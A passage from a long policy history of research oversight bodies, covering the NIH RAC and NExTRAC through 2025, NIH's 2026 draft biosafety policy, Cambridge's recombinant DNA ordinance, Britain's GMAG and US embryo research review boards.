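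The RAC approved Gelsinger's trial when it still had the power to refuse it, and no one can show that the other route would have saved him, so his death cannot be attributed simply to the committee's loss of that power. The more serious failures came after approval. The FDA found that the team had not promptly reported serious liver reactions in earlier volunteers, that Gelsinger's ammonia level shortly before the infusion was above the trial's limit, and that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after receiving a similar virus. Wilson also held shares in Genovo, a company he had founded that helped fund his institute. The university settled a federal civil case in 2005 without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted limits on his clinical research for several years.

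After the death, NIH asked researchers running other adenovirus trials to send in every serious adverse event. They sent 691, of which only 39 (about 6%) had reached NIH promptly, as its rules required. Many of the patients were already gravely ill, and the treatment did not necessarily cause these events. Some researchers had reported to the FDA and assumed that this was enough. Even so, the reporting rule had been failing on a large scale for years without NIH noticing. The rule carried a clear penalty, loss of NIH funding, but such a penalty restrains researchers only if the funder checks whether they comply.

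### Partial revival, 2000 to 2016

NIH gave the RAC back some of its influence but not its veto. From October 2000, researchers could not enrol anyone until the RAC had decided whether their protocol needed public discussion and had completed any discussion required. Local committees therefore had the RAC's advice before they gave final approval. In 2001 NIH brought its reporting rules for adverse events closer to the FDA's, and in 2004 the two agencies opened a partly public database of gene transfer trials.

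The RAC's public meetings were useful when a problem affected a whole class of treatments. In 2002 doctors in Paris found a leukaemia-like illness in two boys whose immune disorder they had treated with gene therapy. The virus that carried the new gene had inserted it near another gene that can drive cancer. The RAC discussed the cases in public and recommended in February 2003 that American researchers offer such treatment only to children without a good alternative. The RAC could not enforce its recommendation, but the FDA could act on it, and everyone working with similar viruses could see the evidence.

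NIH later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, whether the RAC should keep reviewing individual trials. The institute concluded in a 2014 report that routine review of gene therapy no longer made sense, because the field had matured and other bodies could do most of the reviewing. But it recommended that public review continue in exceptional cases, such as the first human use of a new kind of virus or delivery method. NIH adopted criteria along these lines in 2016. That June the RAC backed the first proposed American trial of CRISPR gene editing in patients, the kind of protocol for which the institute had recommended public review.

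Few other protocols qualified. NIH states that historically about 20% of gene transfer protocols had public RAC review, and that only 1% met the new criteria after 2016. It gave these figures to reassure people that local committees could handle reviews alone. The 20% is an average over very different periods, since the RAC discussed nearly every protocol in the early years. The 1% is weak evidence that the forum had become unnecessary, because NIH itself had tightened the criteria for review three years before closing it.

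### The end of protocol review and the argument over it

In August 2018 Francis Collins, the NIH director, and Scott Gottlieb, the FDA commissioner, proposed to end the RAC's role in gene therapy. The formal notice, NIH (2018), also proposed to limit the local committees to biosafety. NIH finalized the changes in April 2019. It stopped registering gene therapy protocols, accepting annual and safety reports on them, and convening the RAC to discuss them. Laboratories still had to report spills and accidental exposures to NIH. Illness among trial patients became a matter for the FDA and the local ethics committee.

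Wilson supported the closure in his 2018 commentary, "The RAC Retires After a Job Well Done", which does not mention Gelsinger. He argued mainly that the FDA and local ethics committees now protected patients well, so a further review added little but delay. He called the arrangement after the RAC lost its approval power "clumsy". He also thought the public needed less reassurance as people grew used to genetic medicine.

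Wilson's view deserves weight even though he had clashed with the oversight system and had an interest in faster trials. His point about duplication is sound, and Varmus, Collins and the Institute of Medicine all made some version of it. He also concedes that the RAC had an important benefit, because its rules forced researchers to disclose animal results and early clinical results that the FDA has to keep secret. Gene therapies for quite different diseases often use the same virus, so liver damage in one trial is a warning to the others. Wilson expected this disclosure to shrink as the work moved from universities to companies, and could only hope that companies would see the benefit of sharing.

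The record of 1999 gives little support to that hope. Reports of 652 of 691 events did not arrive on time even though a rule required them, and voluntary disclosure by competing companies is unlikely to do better. In July 2025 the American company Sarepta acknowledged, after press reports, that a man had died of liver failure in one of its gene therapy trials. Days earlier it had announced job cuts and a stronger liver warning for a related product without mentioning the death. Sarepta said that it had already told the FDA, and that may well have been enough to protect the patients in that trial. But other researchers and patients using similar viruses learned of the death later, from the press.

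The case for the public forum was therefore strongest for rare new techniques and for sharing bad news across trials, and quite weak for routine protocols using a familiar virus. The Institute of Medicine had proposed roughly that division, and NIH followed it for three years before ending RAC review of the exceptional cases too. The FDA took over the decision about whether a trial may proceed, with more legal force than the RAC ever had, but it did not take over the public debate. The FDA's own advisory committee on cellular and gene therapies meets openly, but it met on just nine days between 2020 and 2025, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen.

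### NExTRAC, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, NIH renamed the committee NExTRAC rather than closing it, and widened its scope to emerging biotechnologies in general. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2019) records that the charter continued under the new name, so it was legally the same committee.

In practice it was a different kind of body. The old RAC had a stream of cases, because researchers had to send it their protocols. NExTRAC had a topic whenever NIH gave it one, and over six and a half years it completed four:

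- a method for spotting technologies that deserve public debate (December 2020)
- gene drives (September 2021)
- the use of large sets of personal data in medical research (September 2023)
- ways to involve the public in designing clinical research (November 2025)

The gene drive report had the clearest effect. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than its normal share of offspring and can therefore spread through a wild population. NIH asked the committee whether existing rules were adequate for laboratory work on gene drives, and what NIH should know before funding any release. The committee proposed new rules for laboratory work in August 2023, and in April 2024 NIH (2024) added minimum containment requirements, guidance on assessing risks and extra duties for institutions to the NIH Guidelines. NExTRAC could therefore still examine a new hazard and help produce a rule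 that bound grant holders, but it did this once. Its last two reports covered data and public participation, which are useful subjects but not closely related to deciding whether an experiment is safe.

### Two charters and a last meeting

The committee's end is oddly hard to date, because NIH closed it, revived it and held its last meeting, in that order.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023 | NIH renews the charter for two years |
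| May 2025 | NIH director Jay Bhattacharya emails members that the committee will close |
| 30 June 2025 | The 2023 charter reaches its expiry date |
| 4 September 2025 | NIH signs a new charter |
| 24 September 2025 | NIH files the new charter |
| 29 September 2025 | The committee holds its last meeting, online |
| November 2025 | The committee's final report appears |
| 24 September 2027 | The new charter will expire unless NIH renews it |

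The emails come from an article by the health news site STAT, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted. STAT reported that members had spent two years on their final report, heard Bhattacharya praise it at the September meeting, and were confused that this meeting would be their last. According to Public Citizen, Bhattacharya told them that the closure did not mean any "diminished commitment by me to seek advice". NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) began with 25 minutes of welcome and "recognition of NExTRAC accomplishments".

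Public Citizen dates the termination to June 2025, citing the government's database of advisory committees, which lists cost-cutting as the reason. The date fits the old charter, which NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2023) had extended for two years from 30 June 2023. The best-supported date for the legal end of the committee that began as the RAC is therefore 30 June 2025, or possibly a little earlier that month.

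Four months after telling members that the committee would close, Bhattacharya announced its "re-establishment" in NIH's *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) and found its current activities to be in the public interest. The September charter was most likely a procedural step, because the committee still had a report to discuss and adopt and needed a valid charter to meet. The same notice called the 29 September meeting. NIH had referred to renewal in its 2019 and 2023 notices, and the change of word suggests that it regarded the earlier committee as having ended.

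NIH does not appear to have published a notice ending the new charter, so NExTRAC may exist on paper until September 2027. It is best described as a committee that NIH dissolved in June 2025, re-established for one meeting, and then left dormant.

Cost is a weak explanation for the closure. The new charter puts NExTRAC's cost, including staff, at about $421,000 a year, while NIH spent nearly $18 billion on clinical research in 2022. NIH could have argued more convincingly that the committee had too little to do, but it did not make that argument, and it controlled how much work the committee was given.

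### The other health committees closed in 2025

NExTRAC was one of many committees terminated. At the start of 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, had 273 advisory committees. Public Citizen counts 75 terminations by the end of the year, or 27%: 49 at NIH, nine at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, four at the FDA and the rest elsewhere. (One passage of its report gives the starting total as 375, but the report's own lists of committees do not support that figure.) The *Nature* analysis carried by Scientific American counts 77. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) describes hundreds of experts who no longer meet.

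Most of the NIH bodies on the list were panels that scored grant applications, so the government did not close 75 committees like the RAC. Some closures did end standing oversight. The committee on infection control in hospitals, for example, whose closure took effect in March 2025, had issued 540 recommendations since 1991, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had put 90% of them into its guidelines.

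The White House defended the policy as a way to remove redundant committees. A spokesman told *Nature* that the "glut" of advisory bodies had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. President Trump had also tried to reduce the number of committees in his first term, when he called for agencies to eliminate a third of those not required by law and tried to cap the total at 350, according to the American Institute of Physics.

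Legal protection made committees harder to close. The NIH director could end NExTRAC without anyone else's approval because it rested on the director's general power to appoint advisers. The FDA wanted to close its Risk Communication Advisory Committee in 2024 but could not do so without Congress. This fits Lewis's finding about statutory agencies, but the law only kept the committee in existence. It did not require anyone to call a meeting, and the government's database lists the committee as administratively inactive.

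The FDA's use of advisers was also falling before this administration. The agency consulted its committees on 55% of new drug approvals in 2010 and 6% in 2021, according to research that Public Citizen cites. The administration sharply accelerated the decline, and FDA committee meeting days fell from 41 in 2024 to 15 in 2025.

### What the local committees do now

The institutional biosafety committee has been the most durable part of the 1976 system, though the least famous. Every institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA work must still have one, and the committee must approve a gene therapy trial before the first patient enrols.

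Since 2019 that review has been narrow. The biosafety committee looks at containment level, staff training, the chance that a patient will shed the virus, and plans for spills. It may stop its review after the last patient's final dose. The FDA and the ethics committee handle consent and patient safety. A biosafety committee that is puzzled by a protocol can bring in outside experts, but it can no longer ask for a national public discussion.

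These committees have survived partly because the federal government doesn't have to renew them. Each institution runs and pays for its own, and NIH would have to rewrite its funding conditions to abolish them. Their main weakness is that each university's committee judges that university's own research. NIH has tried to offset this by making the committees' work more public. The University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page describes a new NIH rule that institutions must post the approved minutes of every committee meeting from June 2025 onwards. But anyone who wants to know how the country is handling a new technique would have to collect the minutes from each institution and piece the answer together.

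### The draft policy of August 2026

On 9 September 2025, NIH announced that it would overhaul biosafety oversight altogether. The notice re-establishing NExTRAC appeared the next day, and NExTRAC held its last meeting less than three weeks after the announcement. The committee had written and revised the existing rules for decades, but replacing them was not on the meeting's agenda. NIH instead consulted people through six regional listening sessions, smaller meetings and an online portal.

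The result, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), came out on 19 August and includes a complete draft policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines. The main change is to what triggers review. Since 1976 the rules have applied to a technique, the joining of DNA, so they could cover a laboratory putting a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium but not one growing a dangerous natural virus. The White House had said as early as 1986 that regulators should judge the product, not the method. Although NIH amended the Guidelines many times, they had become rigid in this respect.

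The draft would cover known or potential risks to human health from natural pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms, toxins, and prions, which are misfolded proteins that can spread and cause brain disease. NIH (2026) sets the old and new rules side by side, and the main differences are these:

| Subject | Current NIH Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | Biohazards, natural or engineered |
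| Modified plants | Covered | Not covered |
| Gene therapy trials | Local committee approves all | Local committee approves those using products that can shed, replicate or integrate, or that need riskier procedures |
| Low-risk work | No delegated review | One member or a small group may approve it |
| Lowering containment | NIH approves every case | NIH approves first requests for the more dangerous agents; local committees handle most others |
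| Registration | Committee registers and updates NIH yearly | Institution gives a written assurance, which NIH approves for up to four years |
| Accident reports | Public on request under freedom of information law | Institution posts all of them online |

The draft is stricter than the old rules in some places and looser in others. Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within about 24 hours and file a full report within 30 days. NIH would publish a yearly summary of incidents. A new national centre would collect confidential reports of near-misses, and NIH would promise not to use them for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release. These measures are a sensible response to the problem in 1999, when people had reasons to keep quiet and nobody was compiling the reports. Routine work, by contrast, would need less paperwork and fewer full committee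 meetings.

In March 2026 ABSA International (2026), the main association of biosafety professionals, had supported a similar approach, with a wider scope based on risk and less burden on well-understood, low-risk research. That agreement is some evidence that institutions could carry out the policy, but it doesn't show that the line between low and high risk is in the right place, because the association's members would have less routine work wherever the line fell.

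The policy would keep parts of the 1976 system. It would still apply to all relevant research at an institution that takes any NIH money, whoever pays for the particular project, and the penalty would still be loss of funding. A company without NIH money would still only be "encouraged" to comply. Local committees would still need at least two members from outside the institution.

The draft would not bring back the national public committee. NIH would decide how to contain newly discovered or newly designed organisms and would publish its decisions to lower containment for dangerous ones. The draft's list of NIH's duties does not mention outside advisers. Under the 1978 procedure, the RAC debated and voted on changes in public. NIH's staff may decide as well as the committee did, and probably faster, but outsiders would see less of the reasoning and have no dissenting votes to read.

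Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026. NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy by early December, so the existing Guidelines still apply. The new policy would take effect six months after the final version is published, so the Guidelines will remain in force until at least mid-2027.

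## Recombinant DNA oversight under law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Britain

The NIH Guidelines have never bound a company or university that receives no NIH money. In the late 1970s, Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the British government each closed that gap with legally binding rules. Each also created a committee to review recombinant DNA research. The British committee lasted until 1984. The Cambridge committee almost disappeared within three years, but it still issues permits today.

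### The Cambridge hearings and the citizens' board

In early 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, inside its existing biology building. Some Harvard biologists objected, and in June a local weekly ran a cover story on the dispute. The story reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had fought Harvard for years over parking and land. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that Vellucci and the city council turned a question of research policy into one of public health. People in Cambridge lived close to the laboratories and shared sewers with them. Massachusetts towns also had broad powers to stop activities that might injure public health, so the council could act without waiting for Congress.

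The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Accounts of the three-month moratorium that followed differ on its scope. Scheffler describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, but a report from the time, Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, describes a 5 to 4 vote for a "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments only. The narrower version is probably right, because the review board that the council set up at the same meeting had to consider only P3 work. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the council later added another three months.

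The scientists complied. Robert Neer, who later chaired the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day in 2026 that residents took the scientists' willingness to stop as a sign that the work must be dangerous.

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutrals because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and most people who knew the subject already had a view. He instead appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a nun from a local hospital, a public health nurse, an infectious disease doctor and a former mayor. The board was not wholly neutral, since it also included Sheldon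 Krimsky, who was close to Science for the People and later became a historian and critic of Asilomar.

The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans, but it could only advise the city's health commissioner. Scheffler reports that it wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard literally in 1976, and in practice the board looked for precautions that would make the remaining risk acceptable. It set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its remit, so its question was nearly as narrow as the one at Asilomar. But different people answered it, and the board wrote that its members had never worried about whether the universities would lose grants or researchers.

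In December the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some additions. The council passed these into law by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Its main additions to the federal rules were these:

- Any P3 experiment had to use at least a weakened (EK2) host.
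- Laboratories had to test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether any were living in their workers' intestines.
- Nobody could do an experiment that NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with EK2.
- If NIH lowered the containment for an experiment below its 1976 level, the city's new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to approve the change.
- A violation cost $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

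Cambridge's limit on hazardous work stopped actual research. NIH allowed the cloning of random human DNA but required stricter containment than P3 with EK2, so the city had in effect banned it. David Baltimore of MIT complained to the university's provost that the city forbade work that was "legal by NIH" standards.

### A law that lapsed by accident

Once Harvard and MIT were following the rules, the city lost interest. In spring 1979 the chair of the biohazards committee reported that it had lost so many members that it would soon no longer be properly constituted. By then the law was already inactive because, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), the city had mistakenly left the recombinant DNA rules out of its published bylaws. Scheffler dates this accidental repeal to 1978.

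In 1980 Biogen, a biotechnology firm headquartered in Switzerland, wrote to the city about opening a laboratory and pointed out that the ordinance had lapsed. The city manager reconvened the committee and told it "not to obstruct such activity" but to set guidelines.

The new ordinance passed 8 to 1 in April 1981, with Vellucci against. It added health checks for workers, annual inspections, and a separate procedure for large-scale production. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* describes private manufacturers as the ordinance's main target. The ordinance made them and the universities share the cost of review.

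Biogen had helped to work out these terms, so they could be criticised as regulatory capture, but they gave the public more protection than it had before. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site and to pay fees at a time when it faced no working local law and no federal law. It objected to a full review of its permit every year, because the city might withdraw permission after the company had spent millions on a building, and the council settled for an annual inspection. By 1993 the ordinance also required permit holders to renew their permits every year.

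An early test of the rules came in June 1982, when a technician at Biogen's laboratory poured five gallons of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company was then negotiating for a pilot plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the scale the city allowed. Biogen's president took water samples from nearby sewer drains and answered questions from city officials, and the plant opened a year later.

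### Did the law keep companies away?

Biotechnology executives publicly complained about local regulation, and some in California took it into account when choosing sites. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for rules elsewhere, and Cetus, based in Berkeley, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in the next town.

Biogen's internal papers, which Scheffler found, are the best evidence that Cambridge was different. Biogen told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference". Privately, its American advisers insisted on a site near Harvard or MIT, and an executive in Geneva favoured Cambridge because the political battle there was over, while the neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The private reasons are more believable because the company had a strong motive to sound ready to leave.

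The Genetics Institute, a company founded by the Harvard biologist Mark Ptashne, could not predict how residents would react in cities that had no recombinant DNA law. In 1981 it tried to open in Somerville, where about 200 residents came to discuss the plan, the aldermen would not issue a permit, and the city seemed ready to consider a ban. The company then tried Boston, where it faced hundreds more worried residents and a new ordinance. It moved to Cambridge in 1982.

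Lenders also liked settled rules. A laboratory cost up to four times as much as an ordinary office and was hard to convert to other uses, so banks did not want to finance one that the neighbours might later shut. Banks and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the city's process. The state's biotechnology trade association later promoted a model ordinance based on the Cambridge one, and by 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) likewise concludes that the restrictive ordinance "anchored" the industry.

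That conclusion is a little too strong. Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies to Cambridge under many different rules, and the San Francisco area also built a large industry with lighter rules. The evidence shows that a strict law with known terms did not drive the companies out, and that two of them preferred Cambridge under that law to a town where the argument had yet to happen. The law was valuable to them because the public was frightened, and it would have been mostly a burden in a place where nobody was likely to object.

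The city's motives changed too. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci promised to attack the company at a public hearing but said privately that he wanted it to come, for the jobs and taxes. Depending on the companies it inspected gave the city a reason to go easy on them.

### The Cambridge committee in 2026

The committee, now called the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, still operates. Its chair, Sam Lipson, told Cambridge Day in June 2026 that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in the city. The number of laboratories is probably higher, because one company may run several and the universities also need permits. Lipson (2023), in *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector*, points out that federal rules do not cover private laboratories, so for many of these companies only the city makes the NIH Guidelines compulsory.

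The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires anyone using recombinant DNA to have a permit from the health commissioner, which the committee must approve. The ordinance bans work at the highest containment level. The commissioner and the committee can revoke a permit after a hearing, and the commissioner can close a laboratory at once if a violation poses an immediate and severe threat. The fine is only $300 a day, so a company has much more reason to fear closure. A separate regulation extends the permit requirement to some dangerous natural organisms, which the NIH Guidelines do not cover.

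Under the Cambridge Biosafety Committee's *Policies and Procedures* (2017), an applicant presents its plans at a committee meeting, names two community members to its own biosafety committee, and lets the city inspect the site before work begins. The community members can have no professional or financial tie to the company. If the inspectors find serious faults, they can return until the company has fixed them. These procedures are designed more to correct applicants than to reject them, so the number of permits doesn't show how strict the committee is. Each institution's own committee still makes the daily judgements about particular experiments, and it sends its minutes to the city once a year.

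### Britain's advisory group, 1976 to 1984

Britain began with two expert working parties. The first, led by the botanist Eric Ashby, reported in January 1975, a month before Asilomar, and recommended that the research continue with precautions. The second, led by the bacteriologist Robert Williams, produced a code of practice in 1976 and recommended a central body to advise on experiments.

That body was the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, lists its first thirteen members, who were mostly scientists and doctors, with two men from the companies Beecham and ICI. The government promised to add employee representatives. The full group included trade union nominees and members who represented the public interest, so outsiders had a place in it almost from the start.

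From August 1978, regulations under Britain's workplace safety law required anyone planning genetic manipulation, in a university or a company, to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety inspectorate. GMAG's advice on precautions was not itself binding, but HSE's inspectors could prohibit dangerous work, so a laboratory that ignored the advice took a legal risk.

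In the same year GMAG published a new way to assess that risk, based on a proposal by Sydney Brenner. The NIH Guidelines had set precautions largely by where the DNA came from. GMAG's scheme considered what would have to happen for the DNA to hurt someone, and multiplied three estimates:

risk = access × expression × damage

Access was the chance that an escaped organism would get into a person and reach vulnerable tissue. Expression was the chance that the inserted DNA would make its protein there, and damage was the chance that the protein would do harm. Suppose an assessor put these at one in a thousand, one in a thousand and one in a million. Multiplied together, they give one in a trillion, and a smaller product allowed lighter containment. Using a weakened host lowered the figure for access, and inserting a harmless gene lowered the figure for damage. The figures were rough guesses,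 and multiplying them can make a guess look like a measurement. People using the method did at least have to say which step they were relying on for safety.

The wider membership caused trouble over trade secrets. In December 1977 GMAG adopted a special procedure, initially for six months, for proposals that a company considered commercially sensitive. If the chairman agreed, only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration would see them. An MP asked the education secretary, Shirley Williams, by what authority the chairman had "banned" the Trades Union Congress representatives, and she replied by describing the procedure (Hansard, 1978). Under it, a union member who refused to sign could not review the industrial work that most directly concerned union members.

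### From GMAG to today's contained-use law

The government abolished GMAG when its members' terms ended on 29 February 1984. In a statement recorded in Hansard as *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, the minister explained that experts now thought the hazards "though real, are less than had been feared", and that large-scale industrial processes required different advice. A new Advisory Committee on Genetic Manipulation took over under the Health and Safety Commission, the board that then directed HSE's work.

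GMAG had advised the education and science minister, and its staff had come from the Medical Research Council, which funded much of the research. The move therefore shifted the advisory role from the people who funded the science to the people who inspected workplaces, which is a clear case of absorption. In 1990, the government gave a separate committee the job of advising on releases into the environment (Hansard, 1990).

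The current body, the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification, replaced the 1984 committee in 2004. It advises HSE and other authorities under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, which sort work into four risk classes. A laboratory must notify HSE before it first uses its premises for genetic modification, and it needs HSE's consent before starting work in the two highest classes. The law also requires it to have a local safety committee, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Genetic Modification Safety Committee*.

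The wider membership does not seem to have lasted. Employers and unions fitted easily into the new system at first, because the Health and Safety Commission was built around them, but members for the general public had no similar place in it. HSE's *Independent Members for the Scientific Advisory Committee on Genetic Modification (SACGM)* (2025) advertised for up to twelve new members and asked for "experienced scientists in genetic modification activities". That is reasonable for a committee that gives technical advice, but it also means that Britain kept the legal duty from the 1970s and gave up most of its experiment with wider membership.

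The law is more up to date than the committee's guidance. HSE warns in *The SACGM Compendium of guidance* that two of its six parts, which cover subjects including legal duties and containment, have not matched the regulations since October 2014.

### When the committee goes, what happens to the rules?

The RAC's rules outlasted it, but because they are conditions on grants, NIH can now replace them without any committee's vote. In Britain the duty to notify was set by regulations, so it survived GMAG's abolition, and ministers have had to make new regulations whenever they wanted to change it. In Cambridge, legal status did not protect the rules while nobody was maintaining the law, and they disappeared at about the same time as the committee was running out of members.

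Cambridge has since prepared for the loss of the federal rules that its own law relies on. If NIH were to "discontinue or abolish" the Guidelines, the version then in effect would remain law in the city. The rules of the Lexington Board of Health (1997) and the Arlington Board of Health contain similar clauses.

These clauses may soon matter because NIH (2026) had planned to publish its replacement for the Guidelines in the fall of 2026. The Cambridge ordinance also accepts "substitutions" for the Guidelines, so the city could treat the new policy as a replacement and adopt it, or treat the Guidelines as abolished and keep the old text. The choice would affect work on modified plants, for example, which the draft policy leaves out. Keeping the old text would protect the city if federal oversight weakened, but it would also require 130 companies to follow rules that NIH had stopped updating.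 Ordinary amendments to the Guidelines take effect in Cambridge automatically after sixty days unless the health commissioner objects.

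## Embryo research: a lapsed American board and a British licensing authority

The American board that had to review research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, closed in 1980. The rule requiring its review stayed in force for another thirteen years, and because nobody could satisfy it, the government could not fund the research. In Britain, a research funder and a medical college set up a licensing committee in 1985. It had no statutory powers, and it ran until a statutory regulator took over in 1991.

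### The American Ethics Advisory Board

In August 1975 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, NIH's parent department, barred itself from funding any human IVF project until an ethics board had reviewed it and given advice. No such board existed yet. Officials had given IVF little thought, because fetal research was the main controversy at the time and they did not expect embryo transfer to work in people soon. Joseph Califano, the secretary who later broadened the RAC, appointed the board in September 1977. The HEW Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979) describes the two years in between as a "de facto moratorium" on funded research.

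Seven of the board's 13 members were doctors, and the others included a theologian, a philosopher and a department-store executive. Its first IVF case was an application from Vanderbilt University that NIH's scientific reviewers had already approved. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978, two months after the board took up the case. Califano then asked the board to consider IVF in general. It held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions.

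In May 1979 the board reported that such research was ethically acceptable on certain conditions. For embryos that nobody would transfer to a woman, the main ones were these:

- The research had to aim mainly at making embryo transfer safe and effective, and seek information that scientists could not reasonably get in another way.
- The people who gave eggs and sperm had to consent to that specific use.
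- No embryo could stay in culture for more than 14 days after fertilisation, when implantation in the womb is normally complete.

If doctors did mean to start a pregnancy, the eggs and sperm had to come from a married couple.

The board used "acceptable" to mean only "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". It declined to say whether the government should pay for the research, which it considered a political and scientific choice. But it expected private clinics to offer IVF soon, and thought federal involvement might help settle the questions of risk and prevent abuse.

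The situation did not change, although *Time* magazine had told its readers in *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* that it was about to. The board sent the Vanderbilt application back to NIH, which never funded it, and no secretary acted on the report.

In 1978 Congress had also created the presidential commission on medical ethics that later wrote *Splicing Life*. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1993), policymakers confused the two bodies, and Congress persuaded the department to divert the board's money to the commission. The department disbanded the board in 1980 on instructions from the White House science office. The commission wrote general reports and did not review grant applications, so it could not do the job the 1975 rule required. The department broke its own regulations by closing the board.

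### A review requirement with no reviewer

For the next thirteen years, an IVF project could pass scientific review and still not lawfully receive federal money. NIH estimated that researchers held back more than 100 applications between 1980 and 1987 for this reason. The estimate can only be rough, because nobody submitted these applications, but few scientists would spend months on a proposal that the department could not fund. Clifford Grobstein, a developmental biologist, complained in The Scientist's *Research on the Unborn* of policy that was "ambiguous, quixotic, or even confused".

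In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment published a report on infertility that drew attention to the missing board. The department promised to restore it and published a draft charter for 21 members. Most commenters were in favour. Officials drafted a revised charter in the last days of the Reagan administration, but nobody signed it, and the first Bush administration did not appoint a board.

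The board's original closure looks like an administrative muddle. The inaction after 1988 is harder to excuse as one, because by then officials knew what the board's absence was blocking, and embryo research had become part of the fight over abortion.

A restored board might not have released any money, however. In 1988 an NIH panel voted 17 to 4 that the government could fund transplants of tissue from aborted fetuses, with safeguards. The NIH director agreed, but in November 1989 the health secretary extended a moratorium on the funding indefinitely. The secretary had to overrule a published recommendation to do this, whereas with IVF no official ever had to refuse anything.

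Congress had its own bioethics committee, but filling its seats took more than two years, and it first met less than a week before it was due to expire. It got an extension and met once more, but the senators overseeing it then split over abortion and could not agree on a chairman. The committee closed in September 1989 without issuing a report.

In June 1993 Congress finally provided that the IVF review rule "shall not have any legal effect", and HHS (1994), the renamed department, deleted it from the regulations a year later. The same Act reversed the default. Officials could no longer withhold money on ethical grounds unless an ethics advisory board recommended it, according to the summary in Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 171*.

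This new kind of board could be used to stop research. In 2019 the Trump administration required one to review outside researchers' proposals to use fetal tissue, and the board advised against funding 13 of the 14 it considered. Seger (2021), in *NIH Reverses 2019 Restrictions on Human Fetal Tissue Research*, reports that scientists objected to the board's politicised nature and that NIH dropped the requirement in April 2021. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, makes the same complaint about other panels, arguing that at least five of seven federal boards on embryo and fetal research were heavily biased in the other direction. Neither complaint proves capture, but people who think the appointments decided a board's verdict give that verdict little weight.

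### The 1994 panel and the Dickey-Wicker rider

With the old rule gone, NIH set up a Human Embryo Research Panel in January 1994 to decide what it should fund. The President's Council on Bioethics, a later advisory body, records that the panel sorted research into acceptable, unacceptable and in need of further review. The NIH director's advisory committee unanimously approved the panel's report. President Clinton then ordered NIH not to pay for creating embryos for research, but his order did not rule out funding research on embryos left over from fertility treatment.

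Congress ended that possibility in January 1996 with a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) from Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker. The rider bars the health department from funding the creation of human embryos for research, and from funding research that destroys embryos or exposes them to more risk than the law allows for a fetus in the womb. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that the rider did not cover research on stem cells, as long as someone else had paid to extract the cells from the embryo, and a federal appeals court later accepted that reading. A separate rider stops the FDA from reviewing attempts to make children from edited embryos.

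The Dickey-Wicker rider is still in place. The ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy arm, supports the rider, and its *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025) lists it in both the House and Senate bills for 2026. Congress has since enacted that year's health spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

A rider expires after one budget year, while an advisory committee's charter lasts for two. Legislators have still kept this rider for thirty years because they usually start from the previous year's text, and anyone who wants to remove it has to risk a fight over a bill that funds the whole department.

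### What the private clinics did

Neither the absence of a board nor the rider restricted private funding. The first American IVF baby was born in Norfolk, Virginia, in December 1981, and patients' fees paid for much of the field's growth. By 2004, according to the bioethics news site BioEdge, its gross revenues had risen from nothing to $4 billion.

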